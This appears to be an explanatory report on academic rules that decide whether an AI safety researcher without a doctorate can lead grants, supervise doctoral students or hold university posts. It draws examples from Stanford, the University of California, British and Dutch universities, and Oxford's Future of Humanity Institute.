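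It would be easier for her to take a lesser title. A Stanford professor doesn't need a waiver to name a research scientist as an "associate investigator", or a senior research scientist with a substantial leadership role as a "co-investigator". Stanford Medicine's *PI Eligibility and Waiver Process* also allows professors at the medical school to give the co-investigator title to postdocs and other researchers. Reviewers would then see her name and her part in the project, but the professor would still be the PI.

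Stanford is more permissive in some places than others. At the medical school, the head of department or a delegate can approve certain waivers without involving the dean. At SLAC, a physics laboratory owned by the US Department of Energy and operated by Stanford, senior staff scientists and engineers can lead projects with money from other funders if the laboratory's director approves. Stanford reserves these senior posts for people recognized nationally or internationally as research leaders. A professor still has to mentor any Stanford students or postdocs on the project.

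The SLAC arrangement is good evidence that Stanford can let people who aren't professors run grants, under supervision, without much difficulty. It wouldn't help the engineer, because the research has to fit SLAC's mission and take place on its site. But a university could copy most of the arrangement to give its AI safety research scientists similar rights.

### How reviewers judge an applicant without a PhD

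An applicant who meets the eligibility rules of the funder and her university still has to convince reviewers. NSF asks them to assess how well qualified the individual or team is to carry out the project, as well as the idea and the plan. The ERC's panels look primarily at how ambitious and original the project is, but they also assess whether the principal investigator has the expertise to do it.

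Neither funder tells reviewers to mark down applicants who lack a doctorate. A reviewer could still do so, perhaps without seeing it that way, if they take the degree as a sign that someone can finish a long research project. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) asked for applicants' academic degrees, publications and earlier projects in a call on AI and cybersecurity, although it was open to some people without such a record.

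Strong papers are probably the best answer to this. The ERC lets an applicant list up to ten pieces of research and explain what she contributed to each, which helps if her best-known paper has twenty authors. She can also describe an unusual career path. The UK AI Security Institute considered career changers for the Alignment Project case by case and warned that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered work in the field. That would be a far bigger problem for a programmer who had never done alignment research than for an engineer with eight years of it.

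The engineer may also do better with some grant reviewers than with a faculty search committee, because she needs fewer eminent professors to vouch for her. Schmidt Sciences doesn't accept letters of support. NSF doesn't allow letters of recommendation with CAREER proposals, though she is ineligible for that award.

### Free computing time

Experiments on large AI models can cost more than a small research group can afford, so some funders offer computing time as well as money. The Alignment Project had a substantial budget for this with Amazon Web Services and other providers. The offer was for funding recipients, so applicants had to meet the same conditions as for the grant itself, including the employment contract. The UK AI Security Institute also said it might provide computing time for some Challenge Fund projects.

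Open Philanthropy was more generous to people without a post. Its 2025 call included grants solely for research expenses, such as cloud computing and paid access to frontier models, and it expected to decide some of these faster than its other grants. It encouraged graduate students to apply if they needed more computing power for an ambitious project. Someone without a PhD could have used such a grant to produce the papers needed for a larger application, but it would not have paid their salary.

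### What happens to the grant when somebody moves

The PI often has some control over where a grant goes. ERC PIs may ask to take all or part of their grant to a new institution. NSF may let the holder of a CAREER award move it if the new job is also tenure-track or equivalent and the new department provides its own letter. But the Alignment Project's funders would end the agreement with a university if the applicant moved elsewhere.

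If a researcher designs a project but her professor is the PI on paper, he could ask to move it to another university under a portable grant, and she would have no equivalent right. NSF may also soon have more control over grants. According to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, a draft revision of NSF's general guide would allow the agency to replace a PI, reduce funding or end an award, including when its priorities change. NSF took comments on the draft until 24 August 2026.

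### One researcher and five applications

Suppose the engineer has now published four strong first-author papers on detecting deception and still works at Stanford as a research scientist. She applies to five programmes, all with open calls. A European university has offered to host her for the ERC grant.

| Programme | Does she meet the funder's rule? | Can she be PI at Stanford? | Does she reach the reviewers? |
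|---|---|---|---|
| NSF CAREER award | No, she has no doctorate | Not relevant | No |
| ERC Starting Grant | No, she has no doctorate | Not relevant, since the host is European | No |
| NSF Future CoRe | Yes | Only with a waiver | Not without the waiver |
| UK AI Security Institute Alignment Project | Yes, if her contract covers the whole grant | Only with a waiver | Not without the waiver |
| Schmidt Sciences trustworthy AI call | Yes | Only with a waiver | Not without the waiver |

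However good her research is, NSF and the ERC would reject two of the applications because she has no doctorate, and Stanford would hold up the other three because she isn't a professor.

If she left Stanford for an American nonprofit that does AI safety research and was happy to make her a PI, she still couldn't apply for the CAREER award or the Starting Grant. But NSF accepts proposals from nonprofit research organisations, as did the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences, so all three applications could go to reviewers, who could consider her four papers. She might well be rejected, as more than nine in ten applicants to the Alignment Project were, but it would be because other proposals were preferred, not because she was ineligible.

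Her qualifications and the funders' rules are the same as before the move. For someone in her position, the choice of host can matter more than the choice of funder, and an AI safety nonprofit may be a better place to lead a grant than a famous university. But she would have no doctoral students of her own there to work on the project.

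## Who may supervise doctoral students

The nonprofit could make the engineer a principal investigator, but it couldn't enrol doctoral students. Universities enrol them and decide who supervises them, mostly by job title or type of contract. Someone without a PhD can often co-supervise a student, sometimes from outside the university, but she nearly always needs a university post to be the main supervisor.

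### What the supervisor of record does

In an American department, the supervisor of record is the student's adviser. According to UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), for students in electrical engineering and computer sciences, the adviser supervises and evaluates the research and decides when the thesis is ready for approval. The adviser is also the first person a student should ask about money, and later chairs the dissertation committee, the group of academics who judge the thesis. Doctoral students who can't find an adviser by the end of their second semester may not continue in the programme.

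British supervisors have many formal duties, though they don't normally examine their own students. Liverpool John Moores University's *Policy and Guidance for the Supervision of Research Degrees* makes the lead supervisor responsible for the project's direction, any budget and the student's progress. The lead supervisor must also comment on drafts, warn students whose work isn't good enough and nominate the examiners. The supervisors and the student must record at least ten meetings a year.

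Students also learn a lot from people who have none of these duties. A postdoc might spend an afternoon with a student working out why an experiment failed, and a research scientist might have suggested the experiment. A mentor at a frontier lab might read a draft and point out that the result is unlikely to hold for larger models.

Imperial College London's *Eligibility for Research Degree Supervision*, a set of rules updated in 2014, normally barred postdocs from being main or co-supervisors, though the university accepted that they can play a major role in supporting a student. Postdocs could use the informal title "assistant supervisor", which carried no formal responsibility. Imperial still uses the title, and its *Continuing Professional Development* page now describes a new process for people who hold it.

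A student can ignore a mentor's advice much more easily than the supervisor of record's. If an engineer mentoring the student thinks they should abandon a line of experiments, but the supervising professor wants two more papers from it, the student will probably write the papers.

### The University of California

Each University of California campus has its own rules on who may chair a dissertation committee. Most of these rules depend on membership in the Academic Senate, the body through which professors share in running the university. Membership comes with certain job titles, mainly tenured and tenure-track ones.

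Berkeley's rules matter most for AI safety because the Center for Human-Compatible AI is there. A student in electrical engineering and computer sciences can choose any Senate member in the department as an adviser, including assistant professors and teaching professors. An adjunct professor, who holds a professorial title outside the tenure track, needs an exception from the Graduate Division to serve as one. The handbook's list of possible advisers doesn't include Berkeley's research scientists, so one of them could guide a student every day without being the student's adviser.

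Students can also ask for an off-campus adviser "of sufficient distinction", as long as a Senate member is co-adviser. The handbook's examples are a Stanford professor and researchers at two nearby institutes. It sets no degree requirement for this role, so an engineer with well-known papers might qualify.

She would have more trouble with the qualifying examination, in which students must show they are likely to produce an acceptable dissertation. One of the four examiners comes from outside the department. If that person isn't a Senate member, Berkeley requires them to have a PhD and a publication from the previous three years. UC Berkeley EECS's *EECS Non-Senate Committe Request Form*, which covers both this examination and the dissertation committee, also asks the student to explain why the nominee's research can't be duplicated at Berkeley. That is difficult to argue for AI safety, because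 Stuart Russell and several colleagues already work on it there.

UC San Diego gives more people a way to chair committees. Its *Doctoral & Master's Committees* has a table of job titles for committees formed since autumn 2021. The main entries, excluding medical staff, are below. Universities appoint professors of practice for their professional experience.

| Post | May chair a doctoral committee? | Condition |
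|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track professor, any rank | Yes | None |
| Research scientist | Yes | Must also hold a lecturer or educator appointment |
| Adjunct professor | Yes | A regular professor must be co-chair |
| Professor of practice (full) | Yes | A regular professor must be co-chair |
| Teaching professor | By exception | The graduate dean or Graduate Council must approve |
| Project scientist or research fellow | No | Can join as an extra member |
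| Professor at another university | No | Can join as an extra member |

The entry for research scientists in San Diego's table is the most promising one for the engineer. It mentions no degree, and a research scientist with the additional appointment doesn't need a regular professor as co-chair. But she would have to obtain both appointments first, and Berkeley's advertisement for a researcher in AI safety and security shows that a University of California campus can require a PhD at that stage. If she stayed at her company, she could join a San Diego committee as an extra member with a written justification, but San Diego would still require four of its own faculty on the committee, without exception.

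At UC Santa Barbara, a tenure-track professor from the student's department must chair or co-chair the committee, according to the university's *Committee Nomination Workflow on Gradpoint*. At least two of the three required members must be on the tenure track. A department can ask the Graduate Council for an exception, using UC Santa Barbara's *Committee Exception Request* form to describe the nominee's qualifications, how their expertise will help the student and whether they have served on student committees before. A newcomer from industry usually would not have served on one.

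UC Davis is one of two other campuses that refer to the degree explicitly. Under its *Policy on Service on Advanced Degree Committees* (2021), every committee member should hold a degree at least equivalent to the one the student is working towards. Davis excludes its own postdocs, even though they have PhDs. Outsiders with special expertise may join a committee but not chair it, and Davis expects them to serve only once unless they take up an academic appointment. A safety researcher at a frontier lab could therefore serve on one Davis student's committee but would need an academic appointment to serve on more.

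UC Riverside's *Non-Senate Participation on Oral Qualifying Exam, Dissertation and Thesis Committees* (2021) requires a doctoral student's programme to submit a CV and a memo justifying the choice before even one of the university's own faculty members can join the student's committee without a PhD. The Graduate Division considers whether the nominee's education and experience are comparable to a Senate member's, and whether any Senate member at Riverside has the same knowledge. A department that hired someone without a doctorate might have to defend that decision again each time the person joined a committee.

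### British universities

British universities have set their own rules on supervisors since 1992. In 2017, Stan Taylor of Durham University studied these rules for the UK Council for Graduate Education (UKCGE), which represents universities' interests in postgraduate education. Taylor reviewed the public regulations and codes of practice of 142 of the 143 institutions offering research degrees. *Eligibility to Supervise*, UKCGE's summary of the study, reports that only half required supervisors to have research degrees. UKCGE thought such a degree seemed necessary for effective supervision and suggested that universities consider adding it to their criteria.

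Taylor looked at the rules again in 2022, this time using only universities' public websites. Taylor's 2024 book chapter, *United Kingdom*, reports that 133 institutions gave information about who could supervise.

| Condition | Institutions requiring it of main supervisors | Institutions requiring it of second supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Employment by the institution | 65% | 33% |
| Training in supervision | 46% | 38% |
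| Experience of seeing students through to completion, or a mentor who has it | 40% | None |
| Doctorate | 39% | 30% |
| Active in research | 35% | 23% |

The share requiring a doctorate was lower than in 2017, but the method was different, so this is weak evidence that universities had relaxed their rules. British universities are much more likely to require the main supervisor to be on their staff than to have a doctorate.

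These figures cover only universities' written rules. British universities normally expect lecturers to have a PhD, so the 39% understates how often a main supervisor needs one in practice.

In its 2014 rules, Imperial College London openly rejected the requirement that supervisors hold a doctorate. It said that having one was "no guarantee of good supervision" and that sufficient and appropriate research experience mattered instead. Departments could still require the degree, and supervisors generally had to be lecturers or above, or senior research fellows. Imperial's *Policy on Research Degree Supervision* dates from April 2026, so the 2014 rules may not reflect what it allows today.

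Liverpool John Moores requires at least one member of each supervisory team to have a doctorate. That person doesn't have to be the lead supervisor, so the rule is less strict than it looks beside Imperial's old one. The engineer could lead a team if the university employed her at a high enough grade and a colleague on the team had a PhD. She couldn't lead while studying for a PhD herself, because the university bars anyone registered for a research degree, at any institution, from being a lead supervisor. If she enrolled part-time, she would have to hand her students over to somebody else for several years.

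At Cambridge the length of the contract mattered more. The university's *Supervisor eligibility (doctoral students)* dates from the time of HEFCE, a funding council that closed in 2018, and may well be out of date. It set no degree requirement. A postdoc employed at least half-time could be a supervisor, and could be the principal supervisor if the contract covered the student's whole course, normally four years. Few research contracts are that long, but someone with a shorter one could still be principal supervisor if a second supervisor provided continuity from the start. The guidance left many decisions to the committees that oversee degrees in each subject, and their practices varied.

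The University of Sheffield's *Supervision Eligibility for Postgraduate Research Degrees* (2025) is the most recent of these rules to deal directly with supervisors who have no doctorate. It allows academic staff without a PhD to be primary supervisors if they have enough experience, which the university considers case by case. Those without enough experience can be second supervisors. Northeastern University London's *Academic Handbook AQF17* has an equivalence clause much like York's for lecturers. It accepts "a PhD or equivalent research experience" in a primary supervisor who has relevant publications and works for the university.

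If York appointed a lecturer in AI safety based on experience rather than a PhD, a rule like Sheffield's would let that lecturer supervise doctoral students. Sheffield's postdocs can't be primary supervisors, even though they have PhDs.

### Supervising from outside the university

An engineer who stays at a frontier lab can have a formal role in supervising doctoral students at some British universities. The University of Leeds' *Eligibility for Research Degree Supervision policy* (2024) requires an industrial supervisor to have either an established research record, experience of mentoring new staff, or a research degree. An engineer who has published little could therefore qualify by having trained junior colleagues, provided she understands the level and nature of research the degree requires.

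At Leeds, the team must also include a permanent member of the university's academic staff with at least three years' experience of supervision. Sheffield also accepts external supervisors when a student needs one from industry, but only as second supervisors. At Liverpool John Moores, an external supervisor has to meet the student and the lead supervisor at least twice a year and comment on the research plan and the work done so far. Some mentors would do far more than that without being named as supervisors.

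Such arrangements fit easily into the British system because most universities (136 of 146 in Taylor's 2022 data) already require a supervisory team. A typical team has a main supervisor with overall responsibility and a second who adds expertise or stands in when the first is away. Durham suggests that two experts on an interdisciplinary project might share the work equally, while a specialist working with a more experienced supervisor might do 70% to 90% of it.

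In practice, one person often does nearly all the supervising. UKCGE surveyed more than 3,400 supervisors in 2021, and only 30% said they had always supervised in teams over the previous five years. The sample wasn't representative, but Taylor concluded that supervision by one person may still be widespread, with a second supervisor listed only as a formality.

The engineer could benefit if a professor who knew little about detecting deception in AI models were the main supervisor on paper and left most of the research guidance to her. Loughborough's rules let a second supervisor with particularly relevant knowledge take the academic lead while still learning to supervise. But Leeds normally expects each member of a two-person team to do at least 20% of the supervision, so a professor there couldn't properly supervise in name only.

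### National law in the Netherlands

According to UKCGE, many countries set eligibility rules nationally. In the Netherlands, the Higher Education and Research Act requires every doctoral candidate to have a promotor, who takes formal responsibility for the thesis. Until 2017, only full professors could be promotors. The law now lets a university's doctorate board appoint other staff too, but only if they have a doctorate and the board considers them competent.

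The law doesn't set the same condition for full professors, so in principle a professor without a PhD could be a promotor, but this is little help to someone starting out. If Eindhoven waived the PhD requirement and hired the engineer as an assistant professor in safe AI, she still couldn't be a promotor. Dutch universities usually want co-promotors, who share the supervision, to have doctorates as well. She could probably only guide students informally, with a colleague as the official supervisor.

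A British university can make an exception for one person by changing its own rules or applying them generously, but a Dutch university could not make a junior lecturer without a doctorate a promotor unless Parliament changed the law.

### Credit and control

Formal supervision counts towards promotion. Taylor (2026), in *Supporting Research Supervision Practice*, found promotion criteria for 70 of the 149 British institutions offering research degrees, and 66 of the 70 included supervision. Among universities with separate criteria for full professors, the most common supervision criterion was a sustained record of successful supervision, though only a quarter of them used that wording.

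Second supervisors may get little of this credit. In an earlier survey from 2017, Taylor found that the vast majority of universities with such criteria gave credit only for students someone had supervised to completion as first supervisor. If that is still true, the engineer could be second supervisor to five successful students and get almost no credit for them toward promotion. The experience might help her more when applying for a first academic job. East Anglia asked applicants for experience of supervising PhD students without specifying the role, so she could describe what she had done. An informal mentor would have to rely on joint papers, or on the student or professor to confirm the work.

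The engineer would also have less control over which students she worked with and for how long. Someone else would have to agree to take on each student, even if she had persuaded a foundation to pay.

The engineer's position would be weakest if the main supervisor left. At San Diego, a professor who moves away can stay on a student's committee as co-chair but can't continue as chair, so the student needs a new chair whose job title allows it. Liverpool John Moores likewise lets a departing lead supervisor continue only as a co-supervisor. The engineer might be the obvious replacement if she had an eligible post, but as a project scientist at San Diego or an external supervisor at Liverpool John Moores, she couldn't take over, even if she had guided the student from the beginning.

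The student might also leave with the professor. Under Imperial's 2014 rules, a student who had completed two years could follow a supervisor to another university and still receive an Imperial degree. A student at an earlier stage could follow by transferring to the new university. In either case, the engineer could keep helping only if the professor and the student still wanted her to.

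## University posts open to people without a doctorate

An engineer from a frontier lab could still work at a university without becoming an ordinary professor. Universities have other posts for people from outside academia, and a few come with the title of professor. Most of these posts are fixed-term, and many depend on grants or gifts. Holders usually need a regular professor's help to supervise doctoral students, and often need it to lead a grant.

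### Professors of practice

American universities appoint professors of practice for their professional achievements, and neither UC San Diego nor UC Santa Barbara asks them for a doctorate. UC San Diego's *PPM 230-281* (2020) describes them as leaders in their fields who "do not have traditional academic backgrounds". UC Santa Barbara's *Professor of Practice* (2024) says that most lack such a background, though a few have one.

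These posts require eminence instead of a doctorate, and eminence may be harder to show. At San Diego, the department has to describe the candidate's reputation and explain why its tenured professors and lecturers couldn't teach her subject equally well. Santa Barbara accepts research published outside scholarly journals and conferences if it is of equal quality. An engineer who had led widely known work at a frontier lab might qualify, but one who had done excellent work as the tenth author on other people's projects probably wouldn't. With a PhD, the second engineer might be a reasonable candidate for an assistant professorship.

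Both campuses pay at least the salary of a full professor on the lowest step of the scale, but salaried professors of practice normally work half-time or less. San Diego won't use state funds for these posts, and Santa Barbara requires at least half the money to come from other sources. The foundation in the earlier example could therefore pay for the engineer's post as well as her project.

The professor of practice post doesn't bring tenure or membership of the Academic Senate, and each appointment lasts three years at most. At UC San Diego, anyone working more than half-time in the post has to stop after six years in a row. An American computing doctorate takes about that long, so such a professor would have time for roughly one generation of doctoral students. San Diego also limits professors of practice to one-eighth of the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty, so a department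 with 60 such faculty could have seven professors of practice.

If a post with this title is paid, at least half-time and longer than a year, UC Santa Barbara uses the same procedures as for tenure-track faculty. It asks outside experts for letters, and an associate vice chancellor makes the final decision.

Other universities use the professor of practice title differently, so an applicant can't tell from the title whether she is eligible. Tulane University's *Guidelines for Professor of Practice* accept equivalent professional experience in place of a terminal degree, but the job is mainly teaching. Rutgers University's *Professor of Professional Practice* (2025) calls for a master's degree or PhD. Under Harvard Medical School's *Professor of the Practice*, candidates are ordinarily expected to have a doctorate and at least ten years of experience after training.

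The title "professor of practice" can also bring very little job security. UMass Amherst employs paid professors of practice as lecturers, and the title gives them no additional employment rights. University of Kansas' *Professor of the Practice* states that posts funded by grants or contracts end immediately if that external funding ends.

Whether a professor of practice can lead a grant depends on which job titles the university accepts for principal investigators. Under a rule like Stanford's, the engineer would need a waiver. San Diego would let her chair a doctoral committee if a regular professor co-chaired it. The University of Oregon lets professors of practice advise dissertations in departments such as physics, where the adviser and the committee chair are different people. The chair must still have a doctorate and a tenured or tenure-track post.

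At Oregon, a professor of practice must first join the graduate faculty, and the university nominates people outside the tenure track only if they have a PhD or the terminal degree in their field. An artist could qualify with a master of fine arts, but a computer scientist would need a PhD.

### Lecturers and adjunct professors

A lecturer in Britain is a regular member of the faculty, like York's lecturer in AI safety, but a lecturer in the United States usually teaches outside the tenure track. Tulane University accepts professional experience in place of a terminal degree for its lecturers too, and they can't get tenure.

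Adjunct professors often have their main job elsewhere. The University of California's *APM 280* allows them to work full-time, part-time or without pay, and most of the funding is meant to come from non-state sources. UC San Diego's *PPM 230-280* opens the title to distinguished practitioners who mainly teach, and counts guiding graduate students as teaching.

The engineer could keep her job at the lab and take an unpaid adjunct professorship at San Diego. On paper, this would give her more authority over doctoral students than a full-time research job there as a project scientist, because she could co-chair a student's committee with a regular professor.

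Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who writes often about AI, has held posts of this kind at Harvard. *Bruce Schneier CV* (Schneier, 2017) lists a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in computer science. His doctorate from the University of Westminster is honorary, according to Schneier on Security's *Honorary Degree* (2011). In 2013 he became a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and in 2016 he became a lecturer at the Kennedy School.

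The Berkman Klein Center still lists Bruce Schneier in both posts and as chief of security architecture at the company Inrupt. The Munk School's page *Bruce Schneier* also lists an adjunct professorship at the University of Toronto. None of these academic posts is on the tenure track, though Harvard Magazine called him a "Harvard Professor" in a 2024 headline.

Schneier had been publishing for decades when Harvard's Kennedy School hired him. He has written more than a dozen books, and over 250,000 people read his newsletter and blog. His career is good evidence that Harvard will let a famous expert teach for years without a PhD, but an engineer known mainly to her colleagues shouldn't expect the same.

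### Research assistants and engineers

The posts with the lowest formal requirements are junior ones in a professor's group. The University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) required only a master's degree, or one close to completion. The work covers topics such as jailbreaking, which means getting an AI model to ignore its safety restrictions. The recruit joins Professor Yarin Gal's machine learning group and reports to Gal and Lin Li.

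Oxford offered £35,681 to £39,424 a year for a post open to people without a doctorate. The minimum was more than £13,000 below that of the Oxford Martin School's senior researcher post, which required a completed PhD. Applications closed in September 2026, and the contract ends on 1 October 2027 unless the project passes a review and has funding to continue.

A research assistant doesn't lead grants or supervise doctoral students. For the engineer, with eight years of experience, the job would be a large step down. The job makes more sense for a programmer with no research record. The University of Oxford wanted someone who could produce publishable work, and a year or two of papers might get the programmer into a doctoral programme or a better research job.

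Research engineers do more senior technical work under a similar arrangement. Their salaries typically come from a professor's grant, so they may strongly influence how the group runs its experiments but have little say in which project it takes on next.

### Policy centres and visiting posts

University policy centres write for governments as well as academics, and some hire analysts without doctorates. Ashwin Acharya left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to work as an analyst while studying part-time for a master's at Georgetown University, according to FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*. His new employer appears to have been Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, although the notice gives a slightly different name.

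A centre like this can often choose its own staff and raise its own money, but the university employs the staff and must approve their appointments. Its researchers need any permission the university requires to lead a grant. They can help supervise doctoral students, though the main supervisor is usually someone in a teaching department.

Visiting posts suit people who want to keep their existing jobs. UC San Diego appoints visiting professors of practice for up to a year at a time and two years in total. It doesn't use the title for anyone it is considering for a permanent post, so visitors can't treat the appointment as a trial period. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* lasted six weeks. Each fellow led a project with a mentor's help and aimed to produce something like a research article.

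### Nonprofits that work with a university group

A nonprofit can employ someone who works alongside a university group, as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does with Stuart Russell's assistant. The nonprofit chooses the person, pays the salary and can make them principal investigator on a grant it holds. The employee has no university post, so they could be at most an external co-supervisor.

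A university institute and a nonprofit can also share a project. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes the Global Priorities Project, in which FHI and the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism studied how governments should set priorities and handle risks from new technology. Either organisation could then employ people the other would find difficult to hire.

All the routes in the table except the last give the holder a university appointment.

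| Route | Who appoints | Who pays | How long | Leading grants | Supervising doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor of practice | Department proposes, university officials approve | At the University of California, wholly or partly non-state sources | Up to three years at a time at UC San Diego | Only if the university's PI rule allows the title | At San Diego, with a regular professor as co-chair |
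| Adjunct professor | Department proposes, university officials approve | At the University of California, mainly non-state sources; may be unpaid | Varies | Only if the PI rule allows the title | At San Diego, with a regular professor as co-chair |
| American lecturer | Department or school | Usually the teaching budget | Usually a renewable fixed term | Often needs a waiver | Seldom as main supervisor |
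| Research assistant or engineer | Usually the professor in charge | Usually the professor's grants | Often a year or two | Generally no | Informally |
| Policy centre researcher | The centre, under university rules | Mostly grants and donations | Usually a fixed term | Often needs a waiver | Informally or as co-supervisor |
| Visiting fellow or professor | Department or centre | The host or the visitor's employer | Weeks to two years | Rarely | Informally |
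| Employee of a partner nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit decides | Yes, through the nonprofit | At most as external co-supervisor |

The engineer could combine two of these. If a nonprofit employed her and San Diego made her an unpaid adjunct professor, she could lead grants through the nonprofit and co-chair students' committees with a regular professor. That would come close to running a university group without a PhD, but it would depend on the co-chair staying, the university renewing her title, and both organisations agreeing on how the nonprofit's money reaches the students.

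### A PhD by published work

Someone who has already published research may be able to use it to earn a doctorate, since many British universities award a PhD by published work. The candidate submits a set of related publications with a commentary explaining how they form one original contribution, then defends them in a viva. For joint papers, candidates normally have to state their own contribution. The process often takes only about a year because most of the research is already done.

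The main obstacle is often admission, since many universities offer this route only to their own staff or graduates. A junior research post could therefore be more useful than it looks if it makes the holder eligible as staff. The engineer's four first-author papers on detecting deception might be enough for a thesis, but confidential work for her company wouldn't count, however good it was.

A doctorate would satisfy every rule that requires only the degree. She could apply for faculty posts that require one, and lacking a doctorate would no longer keep her off a UC Davis student's committee. The ERC counts eligibility for its Starting Grant from the date of the thesis defence, so she might qualify for that too, though much later than most people her age. She would still need a suitable post to be a PI at Stanford or a promotor in the Netherlands, and a search committee would still compare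 her papers and referees with those of other candidates.

### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

FHI tried unconventional hiring inside a university for longer than most. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and lasted until April 2024. It hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and AI became one of its main subjects.

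The two detailed accounts of FHI's history both come from sources with some reason to favour it. Sandberg worked there from 2006 and warns that his report isn't unbiased. Ough interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from FHI's biggest donor, Open Philanthropy. Ough includes plenty of criticism, but the faculty's chair declined an interview and Oxford replied only with a general statement.

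In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute launched its *Research Scholars Programme*, which offered about six salaried two-year places and set no specific degree requirement. Applicants proposed research questions and projects, and those who passed the first round did a trial task and then an interview. Senior scholars needed significant research experience, but a master's degree in a technical subject plus further research could take the place of a PhD.

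The scholars did some important work. They helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained AI system could end up pursuing a goal of its own. Two of them worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans on a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. This is fairly good evidence that a university can find capable safety researchers without requiring a doctorate. But the programme was small and selective, and some scholars may well have had PhDs already, since one left for a postdoctoral fellowship.

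Many of the scholars also returned to the usual academic route. Ten left in the first group, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published the plans of eight. Two were working towards an Oxford doctorate or had an offer for one, and two more were starting master's degrees. One of the doctoral students, Cassidy Nelson, was already acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, so FHI was willing to let someone help lead a research team before finishing a PhD, though this team was not in AI safety.

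FHI had less freedom with other appointments. In its early years, according to Sandberg, faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and it had to choose people whose work they would recognise as academic. Senior researchers from outside philosophy were nearly impossible to hire. Sandberg also complains that the rules sometimes limited FHI to hiring people with conventional backgrounds, such as postdocs from elite universities, and that this worked against minority candidates. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to avoid "credentialist constraints".

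FHI relied on short contracts to take chances on unusual people. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of its hires, an approach Sandberg considers necessary because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. The same contracts would have made it hard for the recruits to build their own groups. Under a rule like Cambridge's, for example, they could be principal supervisors only if a second supervisor provided continuity.

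FHI's hiring problem persisted even after Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg reports that much of the money went unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later because the faculty stopped FHI from hiring. FHI also struggled to use money it already had. Staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

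The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, with occasional exceptions. FHI took on no new cohorts of scholars, and many junior researchers left. The institute had grown to about 40 staff before the pandemic, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 size. At the end of 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff blame the faculty, and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He also admits that FHI made serious mistakes in communicating with the university and put too little effort into the relationship. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, said that FHI's failure to cooperate constantly did it serious harm. According to Ough, the faculty's complaints included staff travelling without risk assessments and FHI forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt,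 who led the scholars' programme, resigned in 2021 and criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with Oxford.

A racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public in January 2023, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. The university concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says Oxford told him that the email played no part in FHI's closure and that the university no longer had the capacity to manage the institute.

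Oxford's closure of FHI had many possible causes, so it doesn't show that the university closed the institute for hiring people without doctorates. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, which FHI cared about much less. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, worked on similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, and it outlasted FHI.

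The history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is better evidence about who controls appointments. Oxford's philosophy faculty could stop FHI from hiring even though it had a well-known director, a large grant and plenty of applicants. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation that can hire without the faculty's approval.

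## Why universities insist on the degree, and whether the reasons hold

Universities seldom explain in job advertisements why they require a PhD, but professors who defend the requirement can give four main reasons. Doctoral students learn to choose research problems and lead work on them. Hiring committees can compare applicants using a qualification that outsiders have checked. Universities need somebody they can hold responsible for students and public money. And people who examine doctoral candidates ought to have passed the same examination. An equivalence clause like York's, which accepts experience in place of a PhD, might meet some of these needs just as well.

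### Learning to choose and lead research

A PhD is strong preparation for leading research, as Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, a former doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the founder of FAR AI. Gleave defines a research lead as someone who comes up with research ideas, discards the weak ones and decides how to respond to results. That is much of a professor's job, so the argument applies better to universities than to most other employers.

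The argument rests on the faster feedback that mentors can give. A researcher working alone might need six months to test an idea and learn that it fails. An experienced mentor can often see at once whether it is promising, so a student who proposes an idea every week could get feedback on about 25 ideas in that time. Students can also try to predict what other professors and postdocs will think of a project, and why. Gleave expects a PhD to provide considerable freedom and three to five years of funding, which is enough time to try at least two risky lines of research.

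Gleave thinks other jobs usually teach this less well. Engineers at companies often carry out other people's plans, so they become good at running experiments but get little practice choosing them. Independent researchers choose their own projects but seldom have a mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week.

A university has some reason to doubt that the frontier-lab engineer from the earlier example could set a direction for five doctoral students if she has spent eight years on problems her managers chose. The doubt is much weaker if she chose the problems in her four papers on detecting deception.

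Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team, and a doctorate is of limited use in communications or operations. A university could therefore accept the whole argument and still have little reason to require a PhD for a research scientist job that mostly involves building software for a professor's project.

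In a comment on Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Ryan Carey agreed with most of its points about doctoral training but objected that there were few good jobs for research leads. He said that large funders mostly wanted work in a few areas, and that academics had to teach a lot and earned less than they could by working on other people's projects. Gleave agreed that people with unusual research plans could find very little support. If that is still true, universities could find capable research leads who already have PhDs, and an engineer without one would be competing with them even if every advertisement accepted an equivalent to a PhD.

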